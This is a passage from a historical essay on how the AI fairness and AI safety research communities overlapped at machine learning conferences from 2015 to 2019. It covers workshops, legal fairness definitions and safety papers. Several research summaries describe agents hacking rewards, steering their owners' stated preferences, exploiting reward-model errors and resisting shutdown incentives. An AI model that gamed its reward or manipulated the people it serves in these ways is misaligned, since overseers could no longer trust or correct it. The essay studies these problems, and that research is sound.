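The panellists also disagreed about interpretability. LeCun thought that its main advantage was robustness, and that better transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another, should provide this without making the system less effective. Liang argued that transparency was needed to explain to the rest of the world what machine learning systems were doing. LeCun answered that even supposedly transparent models could be hard to understand. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, but nobody can follow a tree with thousands of branches.

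Dwork said that the panelists needed a clearer definition of interpretability before drawing any conclusions. The three written accounts of the two panels attribute no other remark to her. Her objection was reasonable, because LeCun was talking about a property that might make a system work better, while Liang was talking about what outsiders need to know. A lender's model could be perfectly robust and still leave a rejected applicant with no idea why the loan was refused.

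An example from the healthcare workshop the next day shows why robustness may not be enough even for the people who run the system. Rich Caruana, a machine learning researcher, described a model that appeared to have learned that asthma improves the outlook for pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did do better in the records, because doctors watch them more closely and they may also go to hospital earlier. A hospital that trusted the model might send them home. The model's predictions could look accurate on past patients, because those patients had received the extra care. The researchers found the problem by reading the model's rules.

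The same kind of inspection can reveal that a lender's model is using a home address as a stand-in for race. The panel was therefore discussing a subject that both communities needed, and it included a fairness theorist. But neither Krakovna nor Conn reports any mention of discrimination. Their accounts are selective, and Krakovna was working on interpretability herself, so they could have left out a remark about bias. Still, discrimination was probably not a major subject of the evening.

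The timetable contributed to this. Three of the four and a half hours of sessions were about human-level AI or its consequences, and only Dietterich and Dwork sat on both the near-term and the research-priorities panels. No panel required Bostrom to defend his priorities to Kerr or Brynjolfsson, or Kerr to say what the law should do about a machine that resists being switched off. The audience could hear both discussions on the same afternoon, but that gave them little basis for joint research. *NIPS 2015 by the day* mentions a large crowd, drawn partly by worry about the field's reputation and partly by "scary killer robots of the future".

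The safety community gained more than the fairness community. Legg could present a research agenda to the field's leading figures, and even Ng, the best-known sceptic, accepted that other people should work on safety. Conn concluded that the participants disagreed mostly about when safety work should start, not whether it should. But she worked for FLI, which wanted that result, and Ng gave up nothing by approving of other people's work. The symposium also should not be credited with New York University's meeting on the future of AI a month later, which LeCun had proposed earlier in the year.

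### "Machine Learning and the Law"

Weller organised another symposium at NIPS 2016 in Barcelona, this time with Thomas D. Grant, Conrad McDonnell and Jatinder Singh. It was again one of three symposia. According to NeurIPS, it ran on 8 December from 2 to 9:30 p.m., at the same time as the other two, one on deep learning and one on recurrent neural networks.

Fairness was now one of the main themes, along with privacy, liability and transparency. The call for papers, Weller's *NIPS 2016 Symposium on Machine Learning and the Law* (2016), gave bank loans, self-driving cars and predictions of reoffending as examples. The organisers wanted to tell researchers about new legislation and to help lawyers and technical people make better policy together. The abstract, NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and the Law*, drew attention to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its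 "right to explanation", although lawyers later disputed whether the regulation created such a right.

The discussion covered loans and bail, and neither text mentioned human-level AI or existential risk. Yet one of the sponsors, CSER, was founded to study threats to humanity's survival. CSER's *NIPS 2016* lists the others as the law firm Clifford Chance and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

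The speakers included people from the fairness community, such as the computer scientist Aaron Roth. According to an attendee's notes, *NIPS ML in the Law symposium 2016 notes* (gcr, 2017), Roth explained why a system can be unfair even if nobody wants it to be. One reason is that a bank finds out whether people repay loans only by lending to them. If it rarely lends to one group, it collects little evidence about that group and cannot tell which of its members are good risks. Another reason is that the same measurement can mean different things for different groups. An exam score is a weaker measure of ability in a group whose members can afford tutors, so the program may need to know an applicant's group to interpret the score correctly.

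Krishna Gummadi, a co-author of the covariance method that Zafar presented in Lille, connected the mathematics to discrimination law. He distinguished three problems, including disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when two people who differ only in race or another protected attribute receive different decisions. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that never mentions the attribute still puts one group at a disadvantage, for example because the program learned from biased past decisions. Under a rough test for disparate impact in American law, one group's success rate should be at least 80% of the other's. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply, it should hire at least 40 of every 100 women.

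Gummadi's third category, "disparate mistreatment", means that a system makes more errors for one group than for another. It can result from ordinary training. With 900 applicants from a majority and 100 from a minority, a model that is wrong about 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority makes 45 + 40 = 85 errors, while a model that is wrong about 10% of each group makes 100. A training procedure that counts only total errors selects the first model.

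The obvious remedy is to add a fairness requirement to the training, as the covariance method does. That method uses a proxy for equal acceptance rates because requiring them directly creates an optimisation problem that standard methods cannot solve efficiently. Gummadi also suggested fixing the accuracy an organisation needs and then looking for the fairest model that achieves it. This suits the legal defence of "business necessity", under which an employer may justify an unequal outcome by showing that the job requires the rule that produced it.

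The legal categories can also conflict. A program that uses race may be able to equalise outcomes or error rates with less loss of accuracy, but using race risks disparate treatment. Sara Hajian, who studied ways of detecting discrimination, thought that computer scientists should start from the definitions lawyers used instead of inventing their own. That would make their results easier to use in court, but it would not settle which legal principle should take priority when two conflict.

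The panel discussion returned to explanation. Dwork had asked in 2015 what interpretability meant, and the lawyers in Barcelona could at least explain its purpose. A person who is refused a job or charged three times as much for health insurance needs enough information to challenge the decision. gcr recorded the argument as "If I can't test it, I can't contest it." Private law also provided a standard for judging an explanation, since courts often ask whether something would satisfy a reasonable person rather than the particular person before them. One worry was that people given different information would form incompatible theories of what the algorithm was doing, so there had to be some way to tell a correct explanation from a wrong one.

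Lawrence chaired the final panel. In *Post NIPS Reflections* (2016), he observed that lawyers and programmers both write codes but expect them to be read differently. Lawyers sometimes choose loose wording so that a judge can adapt it to the case, while a program needs exact instructions. He thought that bridging this gap would take time and that social scientists might have helped. He named Solon Barocas, the co-founder of the fairness workshop, as one of the panellists who bridged it best. The exchange did cross disciplines, but they were computer science and law, as at FAT/ML.

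### "People and machines"

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a smaller session on 9 December. One attendee's notes call it a symposium, but the official NeurIPS page, *People and machines*, describes it as a lunchtime session. The listed speakers were the roboticist Sabine Hauert, the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani and Katherine Gorman, who was to discuss how to communicate research to the public.

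The Royal Society had been asking people in Britain what they thought of machine learning. Only 9% had heard the term, a figure also reported in Robohub's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society*. About three-quarters had heard of driverless vehicles, according to *NIPS 2016 Symposium on People and machines*, a set of notes whose writer warns that they are hasty and may be wrong. People wanted algorithms to be safe and trustworthy, and did not want machines to replace them or label them in a way that would limit what they could do later in life.

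These worries do not divide neatly between the two research communities. Someone who fears both unsafe cars and unfair labels may simply distrust decisions made by machines. In its description of the session, the Royal Society likewise listed stereotyping and robustness together as challenges. But it blamed the media for concentrating on accidents with autonomous machines and on job losses, and did not mention the more distant risks that Bostrom had discussed in Montreal.

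By then, safety researchers had their own workshops. Weller was involved in both kinds of event. He helped to organise "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" with Liang and three others at the same conference as the law symposium, according to Cambridge MLG's *A symposium and workshops at NIPS with MLG organisers* (2016).

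## Workshops on reliable, aligned and safe machine learning, 2016–2019

The workshop that Weller and Liang helped to run in Barcelona, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", had first met at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. Its six original organisers were Weller, Liang, Tom Dietterich, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor. Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Critch and Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studied how people could control machines smarter than themselves.

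### What "reliable" covered

Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP: ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, asked how anyone can be confident that a system will keep performing well when its inputs are new or chosen by an adversary. His examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. He wanted papers on robustness, adaptation to large changes, and monitoring (ways for people to judge whether a system still works and step in if it does not).

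The call referred to the long term only in saying that the organisers wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", a phrase ICML kept in its own listing. FLI had used "robust and beneficial" in an open letter in January 2015, and MIRI used it in the name of a series of talks and workshops in summer 2016. Dietterich, Critch and Taylor all spoke at the series, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*. Safety researchers would have recognised the phrase, which an engineer working on surgical robots could have overlooked.

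Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto replaced Dietterich and the two MIRI researchers as organisers of the second edition, held at NIPS on 9 December 2016. In his call for the workshop, Steinhardt added two subjects, awareness and value learning. Awareness is a system's ability to recognise when it cannot handle a situation. He introduced value learning by asking how a system could learn to balance everything that matters to people, and how it should act while unsure. The official abstract, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists only robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring. It omits value learning, the subject closest to long-term safety, though the organisers may simply have shortened the text.

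Most of the talks that day were about engineering and security. According to NeurIPS, Martin Zinkevich gave rules for reliable machine learning, D. Sculley presented a scoring sheet for systems in commercial use, and Mykel Kochenderfer described how he and his colleagues had tested software that prevents aircraft collisions. Yishay Mansour treated reliability as a game. An adversary may corrupt each input *x* with any rule *m* from a fixed list, and the designer looks for the predictor *h* with the smallest worst-case error:

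minimise over *h*: the maximum over *m* of *P*(*h*(*m*(*x*)) ≠ *y*)

Here *y* is the correct answer. Suppose a spammer can either misspell words or add harmless ones. A filter that misses 2% of the misspelled messages and 30% of the padded ones has a worst-case miss rate of 30%, so the designer should prefer one that misses 10% of each.

Safety researchers could use this way of thinking, because they too cared more about the worst case than the average. The roboticist Anca Dragan came closest to their main concern in a talk called "Learning Reliable Objectives". Krakovna picked out three of the workshop's papers as relevant to long-term safety:

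- Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell examined the drawbacks of rewarding a robot for letting people switch it off. A car that obeys every command, for example, will stop on a level crossing if its passenger presses the wrong button.
- Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied agents that learn what people want while already trying to provide it. Such an agent may do better by influencing the lesson. A household robot could ask leading questions until its owner claims to want something easy.
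- Zachary Lipton and colleagues dealt with agents that forget disasters. An agent that has learned to avoid a cliff stops collecting experience of cliffs, its memory fills with safe driving, and eventually it drives off the edge again. They trained a separate model to estimate how likely each situation is to end in catastrophe within a set number of steps, and penalised the agent for approaching dangerous ones.

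CSER, a co-sponsor, counted 29 papers at the workshop and described all of them as AI safety. It said that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". The first claim is partly right. Safety researchers spoke alongside people who built advertising systems and aircraft software, and a researcher could submit a paper without accepting any view about superintelligence. But hearing a talk on value learning between two talks on debugging does not make an attendee a safety researcher. The second claim is generous, since workshop papers rarely count as formal publications.

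Ian Goodfellow's participation is better evidence. He was already one of the best-known researchers in deep learning when he spoke at the 2016 workshop about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. In 2017 he explained at the successor workshop why adversarial examples matter for aligning advanced AI, and in 2019 he returned to the subject at another workshop in the series. He was the kind of person CSER hoped to reach, though one case does not prove a general effect.

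The other sponsors were the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Open Philanthropy Project. Good Ventures, the foundation that funded many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended, lists a gift of $100,000 to Stanford for research on the worst-case performance of trained models and a grant of $2,539 for a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security. Open Philanthropy, too, treated security as part of the long-term problem, classifying both under potential risks from advanced AI. A security researcher could therefore receive money from a long-term safety programme for work on present-day image classifiers.

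None of the workshop's talk titles at NIPS 2016 mentioned fairness. The day before, Weller had helped to run the symposium on machine learning and the law, which had fairness as a main theme and CSER as a sponsor. Weller and CSER had the same roles at the workshop, but the two events were held in separate rooms with different speakers.

Fairness researchers could have answered some of the questions in the calls. In both, Steinhardt asked what to do when the training data depend on the system's own behaviour. Predictive policing has this problem, because patrols lead to the arrests that the next model is trained on. But he did not mention policing, and he invited specialists in human-robot interaction, security, causal inference and multi-agent systems to the NIPS edition, but none in discrimination.

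The third edition, at ICML in Sydney on 11 August 2017, was more explicit about safety. In *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*, Weller, Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) listed value alignment and reward hacking as separate topics. They also asked how human weaknesses affect a system's guarantees, since users may be careless or hostile. ICML's official summary, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, again omitted value alignment.

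Under that heading, the four organisers asked whether a system "reflects the values of the humans who use it". That wording fits a household robot, whose owner both gives the orders and lives with the results. It fits a risk score badly, because the judge uses the score but the defendant goes to prison. A system that reflected the judge's values perfectly could still treat the defendant unfairly.

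### "Aligned Artificial Intelligence"

Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Duvenaud organised the next workshop, which had alignment in its title, with Dragan and David Krueger at NIPS in Long Beach, California, on 9 December 2017. Krakovna, in a report republished as the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), called it a version of "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" with more focus on the long term. It seemed to her that near-term safety, in which she included fairness, was now mainstream and that long-term safety was slowly becoming so.

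In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues wrote that a system must be aligned with the objectives of its "stakeholders", and asked how its behaviour could match the values and goals of society at large. These terms are broader than "the humans who use it" and could include a defendant or a loan applicant. The schedule was narrower, and no title on it dealt with conflicts between groups of people. Paul Christiano spoke about learning from human feedback, Leike about learning reward functions, Owain Evans about predicting what people would conclude given time to deliberate, and Satinder Singh about side effects.

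Goodfellow's talk connected present-day security with long-term alignment. Adversarial examples are easiest to understand in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value in an image by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the image has 100,000 pixel values and the weights have an average size of 0.01. An attacker changes every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, and a person might not see the difference. Each change adds about 0.0001, but together they add 10, which may be enough to change a confident classification of "stop sign" to a confident classification of "speed limit".

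For a self-driving car, the danger comes from a vandal or criminal who alters a sign. Goodfellow argued that an advanced agent could find such inputs with no attacker involved. Suppose people train a model to estimate how much they would like each outcome, and an agent searches for the outcome with the highest estimate. The search favours outcomes that people would like, but also outcomes whose value the model greatly overestimates. A stronger search reaches more unusual outcomes, where the training data give less guidance and the errors can be larger. Safety researchers call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises it.

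One proposed defence is to make the agent cautious whenever it is unsure what people want. At the same conference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented inverse reward design, a method in which the agent treats its reward function as evidence about what the designer meant. If the designer trained the agent in a world without lava, the written reward contains no information about lava. The agent therefore considers it equally likely that the designer wants it to avoid, seek or ignore lava, and if it is risk-averse, it goes around. Krakovna noted that the agent might also avoid gold if gold was equally new to it.

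Goodfellow objected that the agent has to detect its own uncertainty. An adversarial example can make a model arbitrarily confident in the wrong answer, and the cautious agent would then proceed as normal. His argument gives safety researchers a good reason to follow work on adversarial examples. It does not show that defences against tiny changes to photographs would protect a reward model, because an agent seeking high reward is not limited to small changes to the world.

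### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, compared designing a reward to writing a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't state what should happen in every situation. Nobody can foresee every situation, some things that matter are difficult to define or measure, and each party has a reason to exploit whatever the contract leaves out. Hadfield argued that the same difficulties cause side effects and reward hacking in artificial agents.

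Suppose an owner pays a mover for each box carried across a room. The mover has ten units of effort and spends *a* on speed and *b* on care. The owner's benefit is *a* × *b*, because the work is worthless if everything breaks or nothing moves. An even split gives the owner 5 × 5 = 25. But the contract rewards only speed, so a mover who cares only about pay chooses *a* = 10 and *b* = 0, and the owner gets nothing. A larger payment per box would not help. Economists have long argued that when an employer can measure only part of a job, a weaker incentive for that part may give a better result.

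Most movers would walk around a vase even if their contract didn't mention it, because they know what the owner would expect, what other people would think of them and what a court might decide. Legal scholars had shown economists that institutions such as law and culture supply many of a contract's missing terms. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell developed this point in a 2018 paper, proposing research on AI that could fill the gaps in its instructions in the same way.

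Krakovna liked the research direction but thought the problem was harder for machines, because people who sign a contract share some common sense that artificial agents did not yet have. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell could accept this, since that common sense was what they wanted researchers to build. The comparison is therefore more useful for explaining why rewards fail than for repairing them. A court can order a careless mover to pay for the vase, but that threat depends on the mover wanting to keep the money.

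The argument also raises a question about fairness, because the customs that fill the gaps in a contract can be prejudiced. For much of the twentieth century, many American banks by custom refused mortgages in black neighbourhoods, and a system that learned the implied terms of lending from their conduct would have learned to refuse them too. Anti-discrimination law exists partly to override such customs. A researcher who wants an AI system to rely on the surrounding norms has to say which ones it should reject. Fairness researchers and lawyers had already been working on that question for years.

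AIES's *Accepted Papers* lists Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper on the contract comparison among the talks at the 2019 AIES conference, along with a study of what the public thinks of different mathematical definitions of fairness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 NeurIPS paper that Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, took up the problem of the omitted term. In its model, the things people value compete for limited resources and the reward covers only some of them. The paper gives the conditions under which optimising such a reward ever harder makes people's total benefit arbitrarily low, as happened to the owner of the boxes.

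### The Long Beach meeting on values

After the workshop ended that Saturday, another group of people interested in alignment met for dinner in Long Beach, and they spent Sunday discussing whose values an AI system should have. Perry (2017) published the programme, *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, for FLI. He complained that the discussion of value alignment had so far involved mainly technical researchers, who had largely ignored its social and political side. Even a complete technical solution would not settle who gets a say in choosing the values or how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

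The morning session covered "value challenges and alignment in the short term". Its questions included how to deal with bias and discrimination, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability, and how AI researchers were already handling these problems. The artist Stephanie Dinkins was to speak about AI and social equity, Francesca Rossi of IBM about building values into decision systems, and Hadfield-Menell about AI that manipulates people. After lunch, Bostrom, Critch, Krakovna and others discussed superintelligence and human survival.

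The programme thus put discrimination under value alignment, which the workshops on reliable machine learning had not done. It also kept discrimination and superintelligence in separate sessions, as the organisers of "Algorithms Among Us" had done two years earlier. The late-afternoon session, "Whose values? Which Values?", was relevant to both topics. Its organisers asked who should have decision rights when values conflict. A lender and a rejected applicant have that kind of conflict, and so would two countries that disagree about what a superintelligent machine should do. The philosopher Joshua Cohen was scheduled to speak in the session on "Aligning with equality".

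None of the fairness workshop's organisers was a listed speaker, though Barocas and Hardt had taught a tutorial at the conference in the same city that week. Some of the organisers may have attended without speaking, and others may have gone home after six days of conference. To introduce the subject of discrimination, FLI chose people from art, ethics and other parts of AI research rather than from the group that had spent three years defining and measuring it.

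### Safe machine learning at ICLR, 2019

Krakovna and seven colleagues made a more deliberate attempt to bring the communities together with a workshop in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. It was part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which is devoted mainly to deep learning. According to ICLR's *SafeML2019*, the committee included Weller, who had organised all three editions of "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", and Silvia Chiappa, a DeepMind researcher who worked on fairness. In the abstract, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the organisers named fairness among the fields they wanted to attract. They also promised to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety and to look for overlaps.

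The organisers of SafeAI, a workshop at another large AI conference that January, had also written that the field must "bridge short-term with long-term issues".

The ICLR organisers took their plan from a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, who divided safety into three areas according to what can go wrong. Krakovna (2019) gives the workshop's version in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*.

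| Area | Aim | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | State what the system is for | Fairness, learning people's preferences, side effects, reward hacking |
| Robustness | Keep it working when conditions change or someone attacks it | Safe exploration, worst-case performance, adaptation, verification |
| Assurance | Let people check what it does and step in | Monitoring, interpretability, interruptibility, privacy |

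The scheme can put current and hypothetical problems in the same category. Courts were already using risk scores, while the office-cleaning robot was imaginary, but both had a specification problem because their designers had replaced the real goal with something easier to measure.

Fairness does not fit entirely under specification, however. A face-analysis program that fails more often on darker-skinned women may have a good objective but too few training photographs of them, which is closer to a robustness problem. Outsiders need a way to audit the program to discover the failure, and that belongs under assurance. The scheme also works best when someone has a correct purpose in mind but has written it down badly. Chouldechova's and Kleinberg's results showed that people with different but reasonable purposes can want scores that no single system can provide. The designer's difficulty is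 then deciding whose purpose to adopt, rather than writing it down.

A month later, Chiappa and Leike (2019) taught the same scheme to a larger audience in their ICML tutorial, *Safe Machine Learning*. The tutorial's summary gives historical bias in the training data as an example of a specification problem. But the slides again arranged problems by time, on a map that ran from the short term to the long term, with faults on one side and misuse on the other. Fairness and biased datasets were at the short-term end, and alignment and shutdown problems were at the long-term end.

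### Why so few fairness papers came

About 100 people attended the ICLR workshop, which Krakovna considered a good turnout. She sorted the 35 accepted papers by subject.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
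| Privacy | 1 |

The two fairness papers made up about 6% of the total and the long-term papers 14%, so most of the work at a workshop meant to join the two communities came from neither. Krakovna attributed the imbalance to the submissions, since half of those on near-term safety were about adversarial examples. The proportion was nearly the same among the accepted near-term papers (14 of 30), so the reviewers do not seem to have favoured that subject. She did not report how many fairness papers were submitted, and the reviewers may have rejected some.

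If they did, ignorance of the subject is an unlikely reason. The website for ICLR's Safe ML workshop lists more than 40 people, evidently the reviewers. They include Barocas, who had co-founded the fairness workshop, and Joshua Kroll and Muhammad Bilal Zafar, who had both presented work there, as well as Christiano, Leike and Steinhardt. Members of both communities thus helped to choose the papers, although reviewers can judge four-page abstracts without ever speaking to each other.

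Fairness researchers had better venues for their work than Safe ML. FAT*, which met in Atlanta in January 2019, published peer-reviewed proceedings, while Safe ML offered a poster, perhaps a talk, and no formal publication. Researchers who worked on images could also submit to CVPR's *Workshop on Fairness Accountability Transparency and Ethics in Computer Vision*, which met in Long Beach in June.

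Safe ML overlapped in subject with another workshop at the same ICLR, "Debugging Machine Learning Models", which was about finding systematic mistakes in models before anyone relies on them. According to ICLR, its organisers were concerned with decisions about employment, bail, parole and lending, and described the obstacles as "safety challenges". Steinhardt was one of the organisers. The speakers included Deborah Raji, who audited commercial face-analysis programs, and Cynthia Rudin, a specialist in interpretable models who also spoke at Safe ML. Fairness researchers could therefore meet people from the safety community there as well as at Safe ML, which had promised to bring the two groups together.

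The wording of the invitation may also have mattered, because the organisers listed fairness as one of about a dozen subjects and classed it as near-term safety. Someone who had spent years working with lawyers on discrimination might not have searched for a safety workshop or felt at home in one. None of the invited speakers advertised on the submission page was known mainly for work on fairness. Ian Goodfellow, Hadfield-Menell and Catherine Olsson were to speak about adversarial examples, reward design and security.

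Nobody surveyed the researchers who stayed away, so it is uncertain how much each explanation matters. Competition from other venues is the best supported. It also explains why adversarial examples were such a common topic, since many people at a deep learning conference studied them and had no equivalent of FAT* to attend instead.

### The warning about transfer

The workshop's panels discussed what the research areas had in common. According to Krakovna, the main conclusion was that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. Rudin had argued in her talk that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy. The panel also accepted Goodfellow's connection between adversarial examples and alignment, in which a system that hacks its reward has found adversarial examples for its own reward function.

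One panel cautioned that although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, a solution to one may not work for the other, for instance because it isn't general enough to help with value alignment.

The covariance method that Zafar presented in Lille in 2015 illustrates the difficulty. It keeps the two groups' average distance from the decision boundary about equal, but it assumes a fixed set of applicants. A more capable system that also decided where the lender advertises could meet the same requirement by changing who applies. If it attracted only the safest applicants from one group, the lender's decisions would look fair by this measure, even though most members of that group would never receive an offer.

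Krueger and colleagues presented a paper at the workshop on that kind of behaviour outside lending. They imagined a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The prediction is difficult, but the robot can make it easier by waking the owner early, when the answer is nearly always yes. They showed experimentally that agents in a meta-learning setting, where one training process adjusts another, can learn to change the cases they face instead of getting better at the task, and they showed a way to prevent this.

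In another of the long-term papers, Ryan Carey tested quantilization, which Taylor had proposed at MIRI, as a possible protection against bad objectives. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. A quantilizing agent starts from a range of actions that people might plausibly take, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the top share *q*. An action with probability *p* in the original range can have a probability of at most *p*/*q* after this process. If people would take a disastrous action once in 10,000 times, an agent with *q* = 10% will take it at most once in 1,000, however high a reward the faulty reward function gives it.

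Carey changed three standard test environments so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. According to Krakovna, the quantilizing agent avoided exploiting the difference and earned more true reward than either an ordinary agent or one that only imitated people. The method could be useful for a cleaning robot, since people rarely do anything disastrous while cleaning. It would be a poor remedy for discrimination, because it stays close to past behaviour. If loan officers have refused qualified applicants from one district for years, the method gives little protection against further refusals. The panel had warned about near-term solutions that fail on long-term problems, but solutions to long-term problems can also fail on near-term ones.

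The panel's research priorities included adversarial examples that a real attacker might use and more complicated worlds for testing alignment. One suggestion was an agent that builds something new in Minecraft without damaging what is already there. The panel also wanted social scientists to contribute more to the mathematical definitions of fairness, which FAT/ML's organisers had been asking for since the Montreal workshop.

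Open Philanthropy later supported another ICLR workshop, "Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems", with a $3,000 grant. In its description of the grant, Good Ventures says the workshop was to bring together experts in machine learning, computer security and AI safety, and does not mention fairness.

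## Fairness papers in the main programme, 2016–2018

By the 2019 Safe ML workshop, fairness researchers no longer needed workshops to reach a machine learning audience. NIPS and ICML had been accepting their work into the main programme for several years, and ICML had given one fairness paper its highest award.

An early example appeared at ICML 2013, the year before the first FAT/ML workshop. *Learning Fair Representations*, by Richard Zemel, Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues, proposed changing the data before training a model on them. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) summarises the idea as a new description of each person that is independent of the protected attribute but keeps as much of the other information as possible. A lender might receive twenty numbers in place of an applicant's address and work history, and nobody could tell from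 them whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Any model that used only those numbers would approve men and women at the same rate, a condition researchers call demographic parity or statistical parity.

### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

At NIPS 2016, Hardt and colleagues argued that demographic parity was the wrong goal. Suppose 80% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60% in another. A lender who predicted every repayment correctly would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, which would violate parity. Yet a lender could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Dwork and colleagues had already made similar objections.

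Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing people who turn out the same way. Let *A* be a person's group (0 or 1), let *Y* be 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not, and let *Ŷ* be 1 if the lender approves the loan. Equalized odds requires:

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and for *y* = 1

When *y* = 1, the two sides are the true-positive rates, the shares of good borrowers who get a loan. When *y* = 0, they are the false-positive rates, the shares of defaulters who get one. Equal opportunity, a weaker condition, requires equality only when *y* = 1. Perfect predictions satisfy both conditions. The imaginary court score described earlier fails equalized odds because its false-positive rates differ between the groups.

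A lender can meet either condition without retraining its model. For equal opportunity, it sets a separate threshold for each group so that the same share of good borrowers is approved in each. Equalized odds usually requires making some decisions at random as well. Suppose the model approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of defaulters in the first group, but 60% and 20% in the second. The lender cannot approve more good borrowers in the second group without also approving more defaulters, so it has to decide less accurately in the first. It could follow the model for ten of every 15 applicants in the first group, chosen at random, and ignore the model for the other five, approving one and refusing four. It would then approve (10 × 80% + 1)/15 = 60% of good borrowers and (10 × 20% + 1)/15 = 20% of defaulters, as in the second group.

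Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They counted people as defaulters if they left any debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender made money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They calculated its profit under five rules for four racial groups.

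| Rule | What the lender equalises between groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The score needed for a loan | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approvals among good borrowers | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approvals among good borrowers and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approvals among all applicants | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule cost the lender almost nothing, but black applicants who would have repaid qualified much less often than white or Asian ones. Under demographic parity, they qualified more often. Equal opportunity cost 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores were most accurate for white applicants, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy.

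Hardt and colleagues thought the lender should bear the cost. A lender interested only in profit has little reason to study a small group and may refuse most of its members. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of good borrowers in that group as in others, and if it cannot identify them, it has to accept more defaulters. The lender can reduce its losses by collecting better data, while a rejected applicant cannot change the model. But a lender that sets different thresholds by race may also be accused of disparate treatment, which Gummadi discussed at the law symposium that week.

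In the same paper, Hardt and colleagues proved that tests of this kind can miss important differences in how models make predictions. In one scenario, a model improves its predictions with a stand-in for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In another, the model uses only wealth, which affects repayment directly but differs between groups. They chose the numbers so that group, score and outcome had the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Any test based only on those three quantities must therefore give the same result for both models, even though only the first seems to profile people by race. For this reason, they recommended equalized odds as a way to find possible discrimination, but not as proof that a system is fair. To tell the scenarios apart, researchers have to make assumptions about cause and effect, as Kusner and colleagues did a year later when they proposed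 counterfactual fairness.

### Gender in word embeddings

Another NIPS 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined bias in word embeddings rather than in decisions about loans or prison sentences. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from a large collection of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers, so a program can complete analogies by arithmetic. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes.

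"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" (2016) reported how people rated generated pairs of words that stood in the same relation as "she" and "he". Ten raters called the pair midwife and doctor biased. Nine said the same of sewing and carpentry, and nine of registered nurse and physician.

To reduce the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues found the direction in the embedding that separates female words from male ones. If *g* is that direction, with length 1, and *w* is the list of numbers for a word that should be neutral, they replaced *w* with:

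*w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

The product *w* · *g* measures how far the word leans towards one gender. If "programmer" leans 0.4 towards "he", the formula removes that 0.4 and changes nothing else. Words such as "grandmother" keep their gender because it is part of their meaning.

After the change, the program still produced some pairs that most raters called biased, including hostess and bartender (eight raters). It also produced harmless pairs, such as convent and monastery, which eight raters called appropriate. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg reported a more serious problem in 2019. Words with similar stereotypes were still close together after the correction, so "nurse" stayed near other stereotypically female jobs, and a program could recover the bias from those neighbours. Friedler and her colleagues had described the same difficulty with home addresses and race in 2014.

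### The 2018 awards and the number of papers

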